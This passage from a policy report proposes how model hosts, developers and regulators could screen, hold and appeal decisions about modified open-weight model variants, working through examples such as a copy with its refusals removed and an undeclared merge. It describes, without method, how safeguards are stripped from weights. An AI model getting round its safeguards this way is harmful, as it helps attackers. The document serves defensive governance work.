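When one host removes a model, users may upload it to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in 2025 that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hosts could make this harder by sharing the fingerprints of files they have removed. They still couldn't remove private copies, and Hugging Face's terms give every user a permanent right to copy and redistribute public content through its services.

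#### Companies that run models for customers

Many people can't afford the hardware for a large model, so they rent access from a company that runs it. That company can add filters, refuse suspicious customers or stop offering the variant, and its decision takes effect immediately for everyone using the service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to deal with misuse.

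Hosts sometimes play this role themselves. *Unmoderated by Design*, a report on image tools by the watchdog AI Forensics, describes free online demos that run on Hugging Face's own computers and let anyone digitally undress a person in a photograph. Shutting down such a demo stops the people who depend on it, even if the weights remain available.

#### Warnings to defenders

Defenders can use a finding to decide what to fix first. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's September tests, in which GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Companies that install browser updates slowly should treat that as a reason to speed up. Evaluators should warn the makers of affected software privately before publishing details that would also help attackers.

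Lawfare published a stronger version of this argument in July 2026, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and urging governments to concentrate on cybersecurity. That goes too far for new variants, which a host can still withhold, and for biology, where nobody can patch the target. But restrictions do hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping. A host should therefore be able to give vetted security teams access to a variant it has withdrawn from the public.

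#### The next release

The developer of an open model has the most influence before it publishes the next one. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it evaluated the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It acknowledged that it could not control modifications afterwards. CAISI needed more than two weeks for GLM-5.2, so a government evaluator starting on the same day would probably have finished after the weights were published. Developers could give evaluators the weights a month before publication and include a worst-case test based on how people modified the previous model.

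### What regulators can reach

When the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it can appoint independent experts and request the source code, according to its *Article 92* page. Under its *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU.

These powers, like the power to ask for a recall, apply to providers, and someone who removes a model's refusals usually won't count as one. The Commission can turn to the original developer, but that company doesn't control the variant. Still, if the developer offered, for example, to run worst-case tests before its next release, the Commission might be able to make that commitment binding.

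US export controls have a similar limit. Khawam's September 2026 analysis in Lawfare argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that a closed model's weights stay on servers in the United States and only access crosses the border, while published weights have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the January 2025 US rule on exporting model weights excluded published ones.

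The plausible points for controlling a dangerous variant are therefore just before publication and at the companies that run it for foreign customers. It is unsettled whether the Commerce Department can regulate remote access under existing law. If it can, Mayer Brown (2026) warns, its authority could extend to a wide range of cloud services. Harvard Law Review asks whether an AI company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Export controls would also do little about misuse at home, as Just Security notes.

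### Appeals

Hugging Face already has parts of an appeals process. Users can complain to the company about a moderation decision or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. In a public exchange titled *Illegal or restricted content*, staff member no-mad told the owner of a flagged page that they could still open and edit it, and offered to reinstate it once they fixed the problem. Hugging Face also publishes the takedown notices it receives. But one clause lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no notice period, appeal window or criteria.

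Under the draft scheme, a host would give the publisher its reasons within two working days. The host would name the risk domain and the size of the difference but keep the test prompts secret. The publisher could supply missing lineage, dispute the match or upload a repaired version. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision would answer within ten working days. A hold would lapse after 60 days unless the public institute renewed it and published its reasons, so that a shortage of evaluators would not make the hold permanent.

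Users need a right of appeal too, because they may depend on a model they didn't make. According to Mayer Brown, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada has sued to overturn the Commerce Department's directive. If a US agency ordered the hold, free-speech law might also apply. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

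### Expiry dates and declassification

A clearance should expire, because evaluators reached it with the tools and attack methods of the time. Under the draft scheme, it lasts six months if the base model is rated 7 or more and a year otherwise. The same limits apply to worst-case tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports the shorter period. It found that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. So within about half a year of a test, modifiers may be able to learn from open models as capable as the closed models available when the test was done.

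When a clearance expires, the evaluator checks whether better tools, training data or attack methods have appeared, then repeats only the tests they could affect. If nothing relevant has changed, the evaluator renews the clearance.

A finding of danger shouldn't expire automatically, since the weights keep working. Evaluators should review it once a year and lift the restriction only for a stated reason: the original test was wrong, defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit, or an equally dangerous model is so easy to get and run that the restriction no longer achieves anything. In the last case, they should still record that the variant exceeds the fixed limit, because the model is still dangerous.

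### Whether a finding extends to descendants

Only exact copies of a model should inherit its clearance automatically. Quantized copies need a short test of refusals, and other descendants should be assessed on their own record. A current worst-case test also covers descendants made with no better resources than the testers had.

If a model is found dangerous, that finding should also apply to its exact copies, quantized copies and near-copies. Otherwise, a publisher could escape it by changing a few weights. Fine-tunes and merges should start in the screened tier instead of inheriting the finding, because a fine-tune may have restored the refusals and a merge may have diluted the dangerous skill.

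Automatically removing all descendants would go too far. In IBM's Granite 3.1 family, 128 of 147 models descended from two fine-tunes. A bad result for those two would have removed all 128 without anyone testing them.

A finding about a modified copy sometimes applies to its parent model too. If evaluators find that a copy without refusals exceeds the fixed limit, and the copy's maker added no new skill, the parent has the same ability behind safeguards that anyone can remove. The parent should then have a full evaluation too.

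### Five variants

The first four variants are hypothetical descendants of one open-weight base model, M. M has the same size and training as the 70-billion-weight model in the compute examples. In January 2026 its developer tested it without safeguards and rated it 9 out of 10 for cyberattacks, just below the fixed limit for hosting, and 7 out of 10 for biology. With its safeguards, M complies with 5% of harmful requests. Because M is a strong model, the margin for both compliance and hazardous knowledge is 2 percentage points.

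The EU Code's comparison with a reference model applies only to companies that have signed the Code. The table shows what the Code would recommend if a host used the same comparison.

| Variant | One-third rule | Comparison with a reference model | Draft scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | No duties | Passes on ability; refusals may go untested | One refusal test for all copies made the same way |
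| Medical fine-tune | No duties | Fails, because refusals are weaker | Two rounds of screening, then recorded |
| Copy with refusals removed | No duties | Fails; assess this copy | One full evaluation for the whole family |
| Merge with no declared parents | No duties | Passes or fails depending on the reference | Held back for a full evaluation |
| Laboratory's own update | Doesn't apply | Fails in every domain | Full evaluation where screening shows a gain |

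#### A quantized copy

In March, someone uploads a 4-bit copy of M that soon reaches 60,000 downloads a month. The one-third rule does not cover it. The copy scores no higher than M on ability tests, so it would also pass the reference comparison, possibly without anyone checking its refusals.

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows how to check ability with little testing. CAISI ran an 8-bit copy and reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to make sure that quantization hadn't significantly reduced performance. The draft scheme adds a refusal test. Until the host has a result, the host assumes that the copy answers 40% of dangerous requests, as it would for an ordinary fine-tune. With H at 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 and reach at 5.8, priority is about 21, just enough for screening.

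M complies with 100 of 2,000 harmful requests and the copy with 104. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.6, so the copy passes. H falls to about 0.5 and the copy returns to the recorded tier. The host can apply the result to every copy of M that the same program made with the same settings.

#### A medical fine-tune

Also in March, a company fine-tunes M on 50 million tokens of medical text. This uses a hundred-thousandth of the compute that would trigger the one-third rule. The draft scheme still requires screening because medicine overlaps with biology, a risk domain in which M is rated 7.

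The fine-tune complies with 18 of 200 harmful requests, compared with 10 for M. The interval for the difference runs from −1 to 9 percentage points, so the test doesn't show whether refusals have weakened. The host repeats the test with 2,000 new requests, and the fine-tune complies with 180, compared with 100 for M. The difference is now 4 points with an interval from 2.4 to 5.6, so refusals have clearly weakened.

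The host also asks both models 1,000 questions about hazardous biology. The fine-tune gets 30 right that M got wrong, and 28 wrong that M got right. The interval for the gain is −1.3 to 1.7 points, so there is no sign of a meaningful increase in knowledge.

The reference comparison would require a full assessment because the safeguards are worse. The draft scheme doesn't require one, because M's worst-case test is only two months old and already covers what someone could do with M's knowledge and no refusals. At 9% compliance, H is about 0.8. The host reports the weaker refusals to the company, suggests brief safety training and returns the variant to the recorded tier. If patients will use the model, the company should also test whether it gives harmful advice to people who ask innocent questions, which neither test measured.

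#### A copy with its refusals removed

By December, a copy of M advertised for its lack of refusals has two million downloads, 400,000 of them in the past 30 days. Its maker used far too little compute to trigger the one-third rule. H is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, and priority is about 48, the highest of the five variants.

The host skips screening because it would only confirm what is on the page. M's worst-case test expired in July, and better agent software has come out since. Suppose evaluators estimate a 10% chance that these tools raise M's cyber ability above the fixed limit. Because so many copies are in circulation, only $500,000 of a $5 million loss can still be prevented, but the information is worth another $500,000 to defenders and M's developer. The expected benefit is therefore 10% of $1 million, or $100,000, which is twice the price of the evaluation.

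The reference comparison also requires an assessment, but of this copy. The draft scheme tests one strong copy in place of the whole family, including M. If the result is below the limit, the copy remains available to users who accept conditions, and the ceiling stays in force for another six months.

If the result exceeds the limit, the host faces a hard choice, because anyone can make the same variant from M. The scheme would remove the ready-made copies without refusals, ask companies that run M to strengthen their filters, warn defenders and send the finding to M's developer. It would leave most guarded variants available, because removing them all would hurt many harmless users and do little to stop a skilled attacker who already has the weights. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says determined criminals can strip a model themselves, but that this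 is different from distributing stripped models on a mass scale. This is the least satisfying result of the five, and only a decision before M's release could have improved it much.

#### A merge with no declared parents

In May, someone uploads a model from a new account and leaves the parent field blank. The host compares the weights with its library, and the best fit is a mix of 60% M and 40% a cybersecurity fine-tune of M that nobody has fully evaluated. The fit is poor enough that the model may have another parent. The one-third rule again does not require any evaluation.

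The host assumes the worst plausible answer, that the merge has no refusals. This gives an H of 7.2 with zero downloads, and the host screens the model before publishing it. On 800 cybersecurity questions, M scores 60%, the specialist 72% and the merge 70%.

The merge is 2 points below the specialist and would pass with the specialist as the reference, but it fails against M because it is 10 points above M, with an interval from 5.4 to 14.6. The draft scheme uses M because evaluators have assessed it. The EU Code's conditions for a safe reference model would probably also rule out the specialist.

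If the merge has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a full evaluation costs $50,000 and prevents an expected $1 million in harm, because no copies are in circulation. The uploader can shorten the process by naming the models that were merged. If the uploader disappears, the host keeps the file's fingerprint and shares it with other hosts in case the file turns up there.

#### A laboratory's own update

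A company offers a closed model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The company adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training and gives the model a tool for running code. The extra training is 40% of the original, which is more than one-third, so another company that did the same would become a provider. The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer, but the EU Code may still require an updated risk report.

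With the new tool, the updated model solves 31 of 100 cyberattack tasks, compared with 12 for the previous version. The interval for the gain is 8 to 30 points, so the draft scheme requires a full evaluation of cyber risk before release. Screening finds no clear gain in biology or persuasion, so the scheme lets the company keep its earlier results in those areas until they expire.

The reference comparison is stricter. The update scores higher on general ability, so it can't count as similarly safe in any domain, and the company has to reassess every domain. The stricter result is better for a frontier model, because a general improvement may help with biology in ways that a few hundred questions don't reveal. In such cases, the Code should take precedence over the draft scheme.

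The company also has options that nobody has with the other four variants. If the full evaluation shows that the danger comes mainly from the code-running tool, the company can release the retrained model without the tool, or offer the tool only to customers whose identity it has checked. If a problem appears later, it can return every user to the previous version.
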